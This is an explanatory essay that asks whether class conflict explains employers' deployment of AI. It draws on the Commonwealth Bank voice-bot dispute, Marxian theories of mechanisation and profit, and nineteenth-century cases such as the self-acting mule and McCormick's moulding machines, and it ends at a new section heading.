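# Class conflict as an explanation of AI deployment, and the case against treating capital and labour as two unified camps

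## What does it mean to explain AI deployment by class conflict?

Class conflict is the idea that people who own businesses and people who work for them have opposed interests, and that the struggle between them shapes how an economy develops. Some writers, unions and politicians use it to explain the spread of artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that owners deploy AI against workers. Critics answer that owners also fight one another, that workers want different things from the technology, and that consumers have interests that match neither side's. Class is something of a specialist theme even among scholars who are critical of AI. In *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren used a computer to analyse 300 articles from a June 2023 database search. They found words about class mostly within one distinct subfield, whereas words about race and gender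 appeared more widely.

In June 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest lender, put an AI "voice bot" on its customer enquiries line. The bot works out what callers want and passes them to a suitable specialist, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. In July the bank told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because of the bot, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank claimed that the bot was reducing the number of calls, but staff quoted in the union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* described rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders having to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August the bank reversed the 45 cuts. It told Information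 Age that it had made an error and that the roles "were not redundant". The 45 workers could stay, move elsewhere in the bank or leave with a payout.

A class-based explanation would be that the bank set out to replace 45 paid workers with software it controlled. If the bot had worked, money that used to go to staff would have gone to shareholders, and the remaining staff would have seen how easily they could be replaced too. On this view, the 45 workers kept their jobs because they organised.

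A competition account explains the bank's staff cut by pressure from other banks. Commonwealth Bank's *AI about living standards, CBA's Matt Comyn says* (2026) reports that Comyn, the bank's chief executive, told a conference in March 2026 that businesses including Commonwealth Bank were racing to find uses for AI and become more efficient. A lender that keeps paying people to do what its rivals do with software has higher costs, and then fewer customers or unhappy shareholders. On this account, the pressure comes from other owners, and the bank reversed the cut because it had misjudged how many people it needed. Comyn's remark illustrates the account well but is weak evidence for it, because executives have an obvious reason to describe their choices as forced.

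Customer preferences could also explain the deployment. The bank told iTnews that the technology "is making it easier and faster for customers to get help", and that automating simple queries frees staff for harder ones. It also tells callers when they are dealing with AI and offers them other channels, according to Commonwealth Bank's *How CommBank uses AI to protect customers & power innovation*. In that case, the bot spreads if callers prefer its speed or price, and the 2025 plan failed because too many callers still needed a human being.

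All three stories fit the same facts, including the reversal. Outright replacement is not the usual outcome, even in call centres. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 275 customer-service leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which 21% said their organisations had cut human agents because of AI. Those organisations cut 16.7% of their agents on average. Some firms do make large cuts. *Uber lays off 10 percent of its customer service team* (Moon, 2026) reports that Uber made these layoffs in favour of AI in July 2026. But a theory of why firms deploy AI must also cover the firms that adopt it and keep their staff.

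### Capital, labour and class

Capital means the assets that firms use in production, such as machines, software, data centres and patents, and also the people who own them. Labour means work that people do for pay, and also the people who live mainly from it. The labour share is the fraction of national or sector income that goes to workers. If an industry generates income of $100 million and pays its workers $60 million, its labour share is 60%. Suppose AI then raises the industry's income to $130 million and its wage bill to $65 million. Workers as a group now earn more, but the labour share has fallen to 50%. Because the labour share can fall while total pay rises, people who argue about whether AI "hurts workers" are often using different measures.

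A deployment decision is either a firm's choice to use AI in its own operations or an AI developer's choice to release a model for others to use. Arguments about motive often conflate the two. *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, from US senator Bernie Sanders's office, sets out his view that the "AI oligarchs" want "to replace workers". In support it quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, describing AI as "a general labor substitute for humans", and OpenAI's charter, which aims at systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. These statements describe what developers are building but don't explain why a bank in Sydney buys AI.

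"Class" has at least three meanings, and much of the disagreement arises because people switch between them without saying so. One meaning is a person's position in production, which depends on whether they own assets, work for a wage or give orders. These categories overlap. An Australian call-centre worker has compulsory retirement savings, and the fund that manages them probably owns bank shares. A senior manager draws a salary but decides who keeps a job. AAP's *Big bank ‘deeply sorry’ for underpaying workers $127m* (2026) reports that National Australia Bank (NAB), one of Commonwealth Bank's main rivals, planned 2,500 job cuts in 2026. Its chief executive told members of parliament that the cuts fell more heavily on management and removed 15% of the executive leadership group. It is unclear whether those executives count as capital or labour.

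Class can also mean a shared interest, which people in the same position may not have. Information Age reported that before the voice-bot dispute, Commonwealth Bank had fired hundreds of Australian workers and was hiring more than 100 software engineers in India to replace them. Both groups live on wages, but the engineers in India gained jobs that the Australian workers lost. Owners' interests differ too. Murdoch and Thomas (2026) reported in *CBA chief Matt Comyn says Australia must retain economic value of AI* that Comyn called in October 2026 for regulation that would make global technology companies follow Australian law and keep more of AI's economic value in the country. A bank that buys AI and a company that sells it are both capital, but they have reason to disagree over its price.

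Finally, class can mean a group that acts together, through unions, employers' associations, parties or lobbying. People who share an interest may not do this, since organising takes effort and each person would rather leave it to others. People with different interests also often form alliances, so a shared interest isn't strictly necessary. The staff who fought the voice bot acted together, but as members of one union against one employer, not as the working class as a whole.

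### Three claims that often travel together

The statement that AI is a weapon of capital against labour combines several claims. The distribution claim is that AI deployment moves income from workers to owners. The motive claim is that firms deploy AI partly to weaken workers, and that lower costs alone would not explain the deployment. The alliance claim is that owners act as one camp and workers as another.

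*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, an October 2025 report by the Democratic-side minority staff of the US Senate's labour committee (HELP), alleges a deliberate attack on workers in its title, but its opening figures concern the distribution of income. It states that since 1973 productivity has risen by 150% and corporate profits by more than 370%, while the average American worker's real wage has fallen by nearly $30 a week. These figures cover half a century of technology of every kind, most of it before today's AI, so they can't isolate AI's effect. Even if AI were responsible for the whole gap, they wouldn't be evidence of a "war", because income can move to owners without anyone intending to weaken workers.

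In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman describes one way this could happen. He argues that spending on AI is crowding out other investment, especially in housing construction and manufacturing. Data centres use enormous amounts of capital and employ few people, so a dollar spent on one supports less work than a dollar spent on a factory. Demand for labour is then lower than it would have been, wages grow more slowly, and the labour share declines. Krugman doesn't expect mass unemployment. This mechanism would make the distribution claim true even if employers didn't care how much power their workers had and owners didn't coordinate.

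The motive claim can also hold alone. Suppose a supermarket chain installs self-service software mainly to make a strike less effective, and succeeds, but has to pass the whole saving on to shoppers because a rival has done the same. Or suppose the software fails and the chain pays overtime to fix the resulting problems. In neither case has income moved to owners, and in neither did the chain need the help of other employers. The alliance claim can hold alone as well. Employers from every industry might lobby together against limits on AI, and unions together for those limits, in a period when AI happened to raise wages as fast as profits and firms were buying it purely to save money.

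Evidence for one claim is therefore not evidence for the rest. A class account need not blame anyone's intentions, and writers on the left disagree about whether it should. *The AI Gold Rush Is Cover for a Class War* (2025), published in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, accuses the technology giants of using their position "to mount an assault on labor". In February 2026 the television anchor Chris Hayes wrote that the goal was to do to white-collar workers what globalisation had done to blue-collar ones. Jacobin replied with *The Class War on White-Collar Workers Is Just More Capitalism* (2026), which calls this story "seductive" and attributes the layoffs to the ordinary working of the system. The International Communist League, a Marxist group, argues that Amazon's Jeff Bezos need not be "uniquely evil", because any firm that can cut labour costs must do so or lose to its rivals.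 Liu, in *What is the Future of Work in the Generative AI Era?*, likewise finds in Marx the thesis that displacement of workers is built into the logic of capitalism.

Krugman writes that a "crude Marxist" might see only capitalists against workers, and that "there is something to be said for that view", since a shift of income from labour to capital does increase inequality. But Krugman calls a two-class model "much too simplistic", because neither workers nor capitalists are homogeneous, and uneven ownership among capitalists makes a falling labour share a bigger problem. Krugman therefore accepts the distribution claim but denies that everyone in a class is in the same situation. That denial weakens the alliance claim without refuting it, because people in different situations can still take the same side.

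### Different reasons, same choice

Suppose a worker costs a firm $80,000 a year and an AI system could do the same job. A firm that cares only about the cost of the job replaces the worker when the system costs less than $80,000. A second firm would also pay something, say $10,000 a year, to have a workforce that is easier to replace and less inclined to ask for raises. It replaces the worker when the system costs less than $90,000. (The figures are invented.)

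If *w* is the worker's cost, *m* is the machine's and *p* is what the firm would pay for weaker workers, the cost-minimiser automates when *m* < *w* and the power-seeker when *m* < *w* + *p*. Both firms install a system that costs $30,000, and neither installs one that costs $100,000. Their choices differ only when the price lies between $80,000 and $90,000, so an observer who sees a firm buy a $30,000 system learns nothing about its motive. As AI gets cheaper, motives become harder to infer, because cost alone justifies automating more jobs and even a real desire for weaker workers changes fewer decisions about whether to automate. That desire might still affect which jobs a firm automates first.

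The word "cost" is also ambiguous. If replacing 45 people with a machine makes 2,000 others accept lower raises, the firm saves money on both groups, and both savings would appear in its accounts as lower costs. For the motive claim to have any content, "lower costs" has to mean only the saving on the jobs the machine takes over. The money the firm saves because its other workers have less bargaining power has to count as a gain in power.

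Firms' own statements are not much help in judging whether AI caused their job cuts. ANZ, another large Australian bank, shed 3,500 employees in the year to September 2026 and denied that AI was the reason. NAB attributed only 15 of its 2,500 planned redundancies to AI, AAP reported. The Finance Sector Union estimates that more than 10,000 Australian banking jobs have gone in two years, many of them offshore or to AI, according to AAP's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026). Banks facing a parliamentary inquiry have good reason to play down AI's role, while companies that want to look modern to investors have reason to play it up. Gartner (2026) judged that wider economic conditions, rather than automation alone, had influenced most recent workforce reductions. ANZ's profit rose 23% to A$7.27 billion in the year of its cuts, but this doesn't show that AI was the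 cause, since cutting costs for any reason would be expected to raise profits.

What remains is to look for patterns across many firms, in places where the accounts lead to different expectations.

| Test | If the class account is right | If the competition account is right | If the consumer account is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does adoption follow workers' bargaining power? | Firms push AI hardest where workers can bargain for more, even at equal labour cost | Bargaining power matters only through labour cost | Adoption follows what buyers want |
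| Does it follow the number of competitors? | Firms with few rivals are as keen as firms with many | More rivals bring faster adoption | More rivals pass more of the gain to buyers |
| Does it depend on who owns the firm? | Investor-owned firms replace more staff than worker-owned ones | Firms with the same rivals choose alike, whoever owns them | Ownership matters little if customers can leave |
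| Who gets the gains? | Owners in general | A few owners, at the expense of others | Buyers, through lower prices or better service |
| Do owners and workers in one industry take the same political side? | No, each sides with its own class across industries | Yes, when the whole industry stands to win or lose | Often, against the industry's customers |

The row on competitors can count only against a class account based on motive. The International Communist League argues that competition compels firms to use machines against workers, so faster adoption in crowded markets would fit its account. The row on bargaining power is hard to interpret because strong unions may both attract automation and stop it, as the voice-bot dispute suggests. Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 roles, but its workers blocked the cut, so a count of completed job cuts would miss it. A researcher studying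 what employers wanted has to count attempted cuts.

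## How do Marxian accounts explain why employers replace workers with machines?

Karl Marx's theory depends less on employers' intentions than the phrase "class war" suggests. He argued that even an employer with no ill will towards anyone would replace workers with machines, because rivals who did so could sell more cheaply. He also argued that employers bought some machines to defeat strikes. Later Marxists have built on one idea or the other, which partly explains why they disagree about AI even though they all cite *Capital*.

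### The race to cut costs

In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx assumes that goods exchange in proportion to the labour time they normally take to make. An employer pays for a day of a worker's capacity to work, and the wage covers what the worker needs to live on. Suppose the worker produces goods worth that wage in 10 hours but works for 12. The value produced in the last two hours is surplus value, which Marx takes to be the source of profit.

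An employer can get more surplus value by lengthening the working day. Surplus value also grows, with the day unchanged, if food and clothing become cheaper to make, because a lower wage then buys the same living. In a twelve-hour day, a worker who used to need ten hours to produce the value of the wage might now need nine, which leaves three hours of surplus labour instead of two. Marx calls the value produced in that extra hour relative surplus value.

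Making labour cheaper would be a strange goal for any one employer. A shirt maker with a better machine cheapens only shirts, which are a small part of what workers buy, and most of the benefit goes to other employers. Marx accepts this, writing that such a capitalist "by no means necessarily aims" at cheaper labour. He uses a worked example, in British money with 12 pence to the shilling, to explain why shirt makers mechanise anyway.

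A worker makes 12 articles a day. Materials and equipment cost sixpence an article, and the article sells for a shilling. One employer then finds a way to make 24 articles a day while spending the same on materials for each. To sell twice as many, this employer lowers the price to tenpence, which undercuts everyone else but is still more than the ninepence the article is now worth in labour time. The table shows what happens to the money one worker's day brings in. The first two rows are Marx's, and the other two follow from his figures.

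| | Sales | Materials | Wage | Left for the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the old method, price 12 pence | 12s | 6s | 5s | 1s |
| The innovator sells at 10 pence | 20s | 12s | 5s | 3s |
| A rival with the old method matches 10 pence | 10s | 6s | 5s | a loss of 1s |
| Everyone uses the new method, price 9 pence | 18s | 12s | 5s | 1s |

The innovator triples the daily surplus without changing the wage. A rival who keeps the old method and has to match the innovator's price loses a shilling a day on every worker. Marx calls this pressure a "coercive law of competition". Once everyone has copied the method, the price falls to ninepence and the surplus returns to one shilling.

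The lasting gain goes first to buyers, who pay ninepence for what used to cost a shilling. Employers as a group gain later, and only if the product is something workers live on, because wages can then fall without workers consuming less. In Marx's illustration, the daily wage drops from five shillings to three and the surplus rises from one shilling to three. This assumes that workers can't keep their old wage of five shillings. If they can, cheaper goods make them better off, and real wages in the industrial countries have risen severalfold since 1867. The example therefore explains why employers mechanise better than it predicts who ends up with the money.

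Most economists today reject Marx's theory that labour time determines value, but the race to cut costs doesn't depend on that theory, since the table works equally well as ordinary bookkeeping.

### When a machine pays

In that example the doubling of output was free. Real machines cost money, and in chapter 15 Marx says an employer will buy one only if it costs less than the wages it replaces. This is a stricter test than whether the machine saves labour. *Capital Vol. III Part III*, which Friedrich Engels edited after Marx's death, illustrates the difference in a passage Engels reworked himself. An article takes 17½ shillings of materials, half a shilling of wear on equipment and two shillings of wages, so it costs 20 shillings. A new machine would halve the labour and save one shilling of wages, but it would add one shilling of wear, leaving the cost at 20 shillings. By Marx's accounting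 the machine saves two shillings' worth of labour, but the employer was paying for only half of that labour and so has no reason to buy the machine.

Low wages therefore slow mechanisation. Marx reports that the English did not use a stone-breaking machine Americans had invented, because English stone-breakers earned so little that the machine would have raised costs. Some boat owners in England still used women instead of horses to haul canal boats. Laws could speed mechanisation. When the Factory Acts limited children's hours, woollen mills needed two sets of children to cover a working day. Parents would not accept lower rates for the half-timers, so the mill owners bought machines.

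The rule applies to AI with little adjustment. People may keep doing a task that software could do if someone somewhere will do it for less. Commonwealth Bank, for example, hired engineers in India, using cheaper workers rather than machines. Kosar (2024), in *Marx, Automation and the Future of Work*, reports Kim Moody's similar argument that firms choose which jobs to automate based on profitability, not technical feasibility.

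In Marx's account, an employer replaces a worker when the machine's cost, *m*, is less than the worker's, *w*, as a cost-minimiser would. His claim about strikes adds *p*, the extra an employer would pay to weaken workers' position. Marx calls machinery "the most powerful weapon for repressing strikes" and says one could write a history of the inventions made since 1830 for the "sole purpose" of arming capital against workers' revolts. His chief example is the self-acting mule, an automatic spinning machine that Andrew Ure, a champion of the factory system, had called "a creation destined to restore order among the industrious classes". Marx also quotes James Nasmyth, inventor of the steam hammer, who told a commission on trade unions about the machine tools he introduced after the long engineers' strikes of 1851. Nasmyth had cut his adult workmen from 1,500 to 750, and his profits rose considerably.

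This evidence is weaker than it looks. Ure was an advocate, and Marx himself points out that Ure claimed both that strikes sped up the spread of machinery and that they held it back. Nasmyth's profits rose after he halved his adult workforce, which would have appealed even to an employer who cared only about costs. Such an employer would also mechanise after a strike that won higher pay, because the strike raises *w*. Historians have to look at what particular firms did and when to learn whether employers bought the mule and similar machines as weapons.

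Machines can also weaken workers when nobody intends it. Marx argues that people who lose their jobs to machines crowd into other trades and push wages down there, so employers in those trades benefit without having bought the machines.

### Rivals with a common interest

Marx thought that owners had a more general reason to stand together. Capital moves from industries with low profits to those with high ones, which evens out the rate of profit across the economy. Each owner's return then depends on the surplus value that all workers produce for all owners. In *Capital Vol. III Part II* he argues that even a capitalist with no employees would have as much interest in the exploitation of workers as one who spent everything on wages. He concludes that capitalists form "a veritable freemason society" against the working class, although there is "little love lost between them" as competitors.

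According to *Capital Vol. III Part III*, that solidarity lasts only while profits are good. Competition then works as a "fraternity" in which each owner takes a share of the profits in proportion to the sum invested. When there are losses to divide, each owner tries to push them on to the others, and competition becomes "a fight among hostile brothers". Marx writes that the conflict between each capitalist's interest and that of the class "then comes to the surface".

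Workers don't start out united either. They compete for the same jobs, and machines let employers replace men with women and children. Marx says it took "both time and experience" for workers to stop attacking machines and start opposing the way owners used them.

The picture of two unified camps is therefore mostly a simplification of Marx. He held that capital and labour have opposed interests, and that owners share an interest in getting more work for less pay. But in his account a firm buys a machine to beat other firms. Palermo (2017), in *Competition*, connects class conflict with rivalry between firms by reading Marx as saying that competition regulates how class relations reproduce themselves. Critics can therefore point out that owners are rivals without contradicting this account.

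The critic has a better case against the "freemason" argument, which depends on profit rates evening out across industries. Marx allowed that some industries stay outside this process and keep their extra profits. An owner in such an industry, perhaps the maker of a chip that nobody else can produce, has less reason to care what other firms pay their workers and more reason to keep rivals out.

### Does mechanisation hurt owners as a group?

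Marx also thought that competition led owners to reduce their own profits. In one of his examples, a carpet manufacturer spends £3,000 a year on materials and £3,000 on the wages of 100 workers. The manufacturer dismisses 50 of them and spends the £1,500 saved in wages on machinery. If each pound of wages yields a pound of surplus value, a rate Marx often uses, surplus value falls from £3,000 to £1,500 on the same outlay of £6,000, and the rate of profit falls from 50% to 25%.

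The first manufacturer to mechanise avoids a fall in the rate of profit by underselling the others. The rate falls once the method has spread and that advantage has gone. According to *Capital Vol. III Part III*, no capitalist "voluntarily introduces" a method that reduces the rate of profit, but the general rate falls regardless of what any of them wants. Marx called this a tendency because other forces work against it. Machines become cheaper, for instance, and Liu notes that mechanisation can raise surplus value per pound of wages by enough to offset the fall. If the tendency did prevail, mechanisation would serve capital as a whole badly, even though it benefited the first firm to adopt it, and owners would do better to agree not to mechanise.

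In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved that cost-cutting technology cannot lower the general rate of profit as long as real wages stay the same and certain other conditions hold. Suppose an economy produces only corn, and growing 100 tonnes takes 50 tonnes of seed and 30 tonnes of wages. Owners lay out 80 tonnes and make a profit of 25%. A new method needs 60 tonnes of seed but only 15 tonnes of wages. It uses more capital and less labour, as in Marx's account, but the total outlay falls to 75 tonnes and the profit rises to 33%. Owners would adopt a new method only if it cost less than 80 tonnes, and any method that costs less than that yields a profit above 25%.

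With several industries the result is less obvious, because a new method changes prices. Nakatani and Hagiwara (1997), in *Product Innovation and the Rate of Profit*, give a short proof for an economy that makes machines and consumer goods. Let a machine cost *q* units of consumer goods. Making a machine takes *a₁* machines and *l₁* hours of labour, making a unit of consumer goods takes *a₂* machines and *l₂* hours, and an hour's wage buys *b* units of consumer goods. If both industries earn the profit rate *r*, then

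*q* = (1 + *r*)(*a₁q* + *bl₁*)

1 = (1 + *r*)(*a₂q* + *bl₂*)

On each line, price equals cost plus profit. A higher *q* raises the profit rate of firms that make machines and lowers it for the consumer goods firms that buy them. Only one value of *q* gives both industries the same rate. If a machine maker finds a method that costs less at current prices, making machines becomes more profitable, capital flows in, and *q* falls. Cheaper machines then raise profits in consumer goods until the two rates are equal again, at a higher level than before. The same reasoning applies if the new method appears in consumer goods. But a cheaper way of making luxuries that neither workers nor other industries use doesn't change the general rate.

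Bowles, who gave a simple version of the proof, noted that it "clearly does not disprove" Marx's claim that the rate of profit tends to fall. But it does imply, as Nakatani and Hagiwara put it, that if the rate of profit falls in the long run, the reason must be a rise in real wages. In the corn economy, a pay rise of one third after the new method arrives takes the wage bill from 15 tonnes to 20 and profit back to 25%, and a bigger rise takes profit lower. *Marx after Okishio* (Basu and Orellana, 2022) works out conditions under which this happens. If workers are strong enough to stop the rate of exploitation from rising as productivity grows, cost-cutting machines can be followed by lower profits, but workers will then have shared in the gains, which is not the outcome people fear from AI.

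Some Marxists reject the theorem itself. Freeman (1998), in *A general refutation of Okishio's theorem*, argues that it holds only in a framework that determines all prices at once, and fails in one that follows them through time. *The Okishio Theorem*, a hostile "obituary", lists among the theorem's premises that the prices of inputs and outputs are equal at the start. But a firm buys equipment at today's price and sells the output later, perhaps after innovation has made both cheaper, so its return on what it paid can be lower than the equations imply. Nakatani and Hagiwara reply that related objections require owners' expectations to stay wrong in the long run. That reply is reasonable for a settled technology, but less reassuring for one that changes so fast that equipment keeps losing its value early.

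Okishio's theorem also assumes that firms can sell what they produce, so it doesn't address the sales they may lose when they replace workers with machines. Marx observed that dismissal turns workers from buyers into "non-buyers", and modern models in which competing firms automate too much start from a similar loss of sales.

The theories differ most sharply in an economy where almost nobody works. Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, opens with this case. If only labour creates surplus value and firms employ almost none, surplus value and the rate of profit must both be close to zero, however hard the remaining workers work, and capitalists would stop investing. But in the corn economy, a method that needed 60 tonnes of seed and no workers would yield a profit of 67%. The Marxian prediction that full automation would cause a collapse therefore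 depends on the labour theory of value. There might still be nobody to buy the corn, but that would be a shortage of demand rather than of surplus value.

### Skill and control

Marx's adoption rule treats a job as a fixed unit that a machine either takes over or leaves alone. The American writer Harry Braverman, in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), asked how managers reorganise a job before any machine arrives. He built on the work of Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early computing machines. Babbage observed in 1832 that an employer who divides work into steps can buy exactly the skill each step needs. Suppose a day's work includes two hours that require someone who earns £40 an hour and six hours that anyone could do for £15 an hour. Hiring the skilled worker for the whole day costs £320, while splitting the job costs £170.

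Pasquinelli (2025), in *Vectors for Workers*, summarises the three principles that Braverman found in "scientific management", the system that the engineer Frederick Taylor promoted in the early twentieth century. Managers collect what workers know and reduce it to rules. They move planning and judgement from the workshop to an office. Then they use their monopoly of that knowledge to prescribe each step of the work. This makes the job easier to mechanise, because someone has already written down what the machine must do. In a call centre, for example, managers could sort enquiries into types and script the answers, and software could then take over the scripted calls.

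Deskilling saves the employer £150 a day in the example above and makes the skilled worker easier to replace, and these two effects are hard to separate. The economist Stephen Marglin argued in *What Do Bosses Do?* (1974) that control had been the main purpose from the beginning. Adam Smith had explained the division of labour in a pin factory partly by the time workers save by not switching tasks. Marglin replied that one person could save that time by drawing wire for several days, then cutting it for several days, and so on through the other steps. He argued that specialisation created a role for the boss, since workers who each knew one step could not sell a finished pin without someone to coordinate them. Similarly, he argued that bringing workers under one roof in the early factories let employers supervise them and get longer, steadier work out of them, so output rose because people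 put in more labour, not because the method was technically better.

The historian David Landes answered in *What Do Bosses Really Do?* (1986) that specialisation cut costs, partly because, as Babbage had argued, employers could give the simple steps to cheaper workers. He reasoned that if bosses had contributed nothing, workers or rival merchants could have bypassed them and kept their profit. On his account, factories displaced work at home when powered machinery made them cheaper.

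Landes's point about rivals is strong where workers can afford to set up on their own, but weaker where they lack the capital, because an arrangement that merely shifts income to the employer can then survive. Supervision that makes people work harder for the same pay also lowers the employer's cost per pin, so it survives competition even though the workers are worse off. Competition therefore favours methods that are profitable to whoever runs the firm, which need not be those that produce the most from a given amount of effort. A firm's commercial success with an AI monitoring or scheduling system is thus not enough to show that the system got more output from the same effort.

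### Marxian writing on AI

Recent Marxian writers agree that employers will use AI to get more out of workers for less, but disagree about whether it will leave many people without work. Liu contrasts Marx with David Ricardo, who came to believe that machines could leave workers permanently unemployed. On Liu's reading, Marx thought mass technological unemployment was unlikely under capitalism because displaced workers need to earn a living and so accept lower wages, which makes further machines less worth buying. Kosar also argues that, for Marx, automation and the growth of the working class go together, because machine-heavy production in some industries makes labour-heavy production necessary in other industries and countries.

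Liu's argument holds only if there is a wage at which the displaced person is cheaper than the machine and can still survive. In the nineteenth century there usually was one. If the price of AI keeps falling, that wage could drop below the cost of food and rent in some occupations, and low wages would then no longer protect jobs there. The safest jobs would be those that AI can't do or that customers want a person to do, and Marx's adoption rule doesn't predict how many of them there will be.

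In Jacobin's *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (August 2026), Nuno Teles expects employers to use AI to deskill work and hold down pay, which is where Braverman also saw the danger. Teles notes that predictions of mass job destruction coincide with historically high employment, and says that building data centres and their power and water supplies is now arguably creating more jobs than AI destroys. He regards the "job apocalypse" as partly a marketing story that AI companies tell investors. His prediction can be tested. If he is right, pay and skill requirements should fall in occupations that use AI heavily, even where the number of jobs holds up.

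Pasquinelli gives workers' resistance a larger role. He argues that employers have automated where labour was costly and resistance strong, and that AI systems take their form from how people divide and coordinate their work. He also suggests that the current wave of AI "is directed to neutralise" global protest movements and a new class of knowledge workers. Supporting such a broad claim about motive would take evidence of what developers and their customers decided and why, not just a parallel with how earlier technologies developed.

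Aaron Benanav, a historian of work who also draws on Marx, doubts that automation explains much of the weak demand for labour. Kosar reports that Benanav found no long-run technological unemployment in several countries, where unemployment rises in crises and later returns to its earlier level. Service jobs absorb the people whom industry no longer needs, but inequality grows. Pasquinelli writes that Benanav and others in this tradition blame falling profits and investment for underemployment. Slower growth can reduce employment even if machines improve no faster than before. If output grows by 3% a year and output per worker by 2%, employment grows by about 1% a year. If output growth slows to 1% while output per worker still grows by 2%, employment shrinks by about 1% a year.

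Matthew Cole, whose 2025 criticism Pasquinelli also reports, objects that this replaces "technological determinism with economic determinism" and neglects class struggle. A more practical problem is that Benanav's evidence predates the current generation of AI, and his explanation involves weak investment, whereas Teles describes an investment boom. If stagnation is still the main cause of weak hiring, hiring should be weak across the economy, including in jobs that AI barely affects. If AI is the cause, hiring should weaken most in the occupations where firms use it, even while those firms' output grows.

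## Did employers in the past choose machines in order to weaken workers?

Some employers did. One Chicago manufacturer apparently used machines for three years even though they made worse castings at a higher cost than the skilled men they had replaced. It is much harder to say how many employers did this, because historians usually found such cases by studying strikes.

The historical argument still has advocates. In *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (Jacobin, 2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely traces the AI industry back to Charles Babbage and argues that the first computers were designed "with labor discipline in mind". Lovely writes that for bosses "cost savings alone are only part of the attraction", because automation also weakens workers' bargaining power.

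The claim about Babbage is only partly right. He did study how to divide and supervise work, and he drew on a French project that had split the calculation of mathematical tables into steps simple enough for people who could only add and subtract. But he designed his first calculating engine to produce tables without errors, and he never finished a full-sized one, so no employer could use it on a workforce. Lovely also quotes him on machinery as a check against "the inattention, the idleness, or the dishonesty of human agents", but in that passage of his 1832 book on manufacturing, Babbage was introducing devices that count and record, not his calculating engines. Lovely's other claim, that machines gave employers a way to replace strikers, has much better support.

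### The self-acting mule

A spinning mule draws out and twists cotton into yarn on hundreds of spindles at once. On early versions, a skilled man had to push the carriage back and guide the yarn as it wound. The self-acting mule did both automatically.

The origin of the self-acting mule fits the claim that employers chose machines to weaken workers well. Parliament legalised unions in 1824, and mule spinners went on strike that year and the next. According to Aurich and Dittmar (2023), in *The Political Economy of Innovation in the Industrial Revolution*, factory owners facing the strike hired the engineer Richard Roberts to develop the machine, which he patented in 1825. Spinners' wages had not risen beforehand, so a higher wage bill can't explain the timing. An observer wrote in 1836 that inventors had worked on the problem for 24 years, but "most eagerly" when manufacturers faced a strike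 or the threat of one. Similarly, the engineer William Fairbairn recalled that he argued with his men during the boilermakers' strike of 1837, failed, and "determined to do without them", which led him to develop a riveting machine.

These employers also had a financial motive, because a strike by a few dozen spinners could idle a whole mill. But if they saved money by ending the spinners' power to stop work, that saving counts as a gain in power rather than a lower cost of doing the job.

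The self-acting mule weakened skilled spinners less than mill owners had hoped. Aurich and Dittmar report that wages on the hand mule fell and that the new machines brought lower-paid jobs, but skilled men stayed in charge of the self-acting mules too. The economic historian William Lazonick explained in a 1979 article that these men also recruited and supervised the assistants who mended broken threads, and that mill owners found it easier to leave them in that role than to build a new system of supervision. Competition between mills also made it hard for owners to hold out together against the spinners, who went on to build one of the strongest unions in Britain. Lazonick's *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique* (1981) compared British with American spinning in the later nineteenth century and argued that relations between employers and workers affected which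 techniques each country used.

Mills that had no dispute with their spinners eventually bought self-acting mules too, though mills making the finest yarns kept the hand mule for decades. The strike helps explain why Roberts built the machine in 1825, but not why a mill owner bought one in 1850, when a rival was already using it to make cheaper yarn.

### McCormick's moulding machines

Cyrus McCormick II ran his family's harvesting-machine factory in Chicago. In 1885 a strike forced him to reverse a 15% wage cut, according to MDWiki's *Cyrus Hall McCormick II*. The moulders, skilled men who made the iron castings, led the strike. Parsons (1885) reported in *Victory in the McCormick’s Strike* that one member of the strike committee said the main cause in the foundry was "persecution". Parsons was writing for The Alarm, an anarchist newspaper that openly sided with the strikers.

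McCormick then installed pneumatic moulding machines at an estimated cost of $500,000. Winner (1986), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, bases his account of what followed on research by the historian Robert Ozanne. McCormick saw the machines as a way to "weed out the bad element among the men", meaning the moulders who had organised the union. Unskilled labourers operated the machines, which produced worse castings at a higher cost. McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, but by then the union was gone.

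McCormick's choice is the kind of evidence needed to show that employers chose machines to weaken workers. An employer who cared only about the cost of the job would not choose a machine that cost more than the workers. The choice makes sense if McCormick was willing to pay extra to get rid of the union.

However, the machines were new and largely untested when he bought them. He may have expected them to save money and been wrong, just as Commonwealth Bank misjudged its voice bot. The poor castings are therefore weaker evidence of his motive than his remark about the "bad element". He also locked out the union in February 1886 and hired non-union workers, according to Octane Press' *The Haymarket Affair*, and Chicago's police were suppressing the labour movement in the same period. The machines probably helped him against the union, because they let him use people who could not mould by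 hand, but it is impossible to say how much. The company remained hostile to unions for decades, although Spectre's *What Happened at Harvester?* describes how workers, with Communist support from the 1930s, made its plants strongholds of a radical union.

Other foundries adopted moulding machines for more ordinary commercial reasons. Kennedy (1911), writing in a socialist magazine and with no wish to flatter employers, argued in *Banishing Skill from the Foundry* that the moulders' hostility was justified and had slowed adoption, but that economic forces "beyond the control of either molders or foundry owners" kept making the machines more profitable. The moulders' union eventually dropped its opposition and admitted machine operators as members. Even then, *The Rocky Road to Mass Production* (Harris, 2000) found that mechanisation had a slow and limited effect on American foundries between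 1890 and 1940. If many foundry owners had been willing to pay as much as McCormick to get rid of their moulders, the machines should have spread faster.

### Who programs the machine tool?

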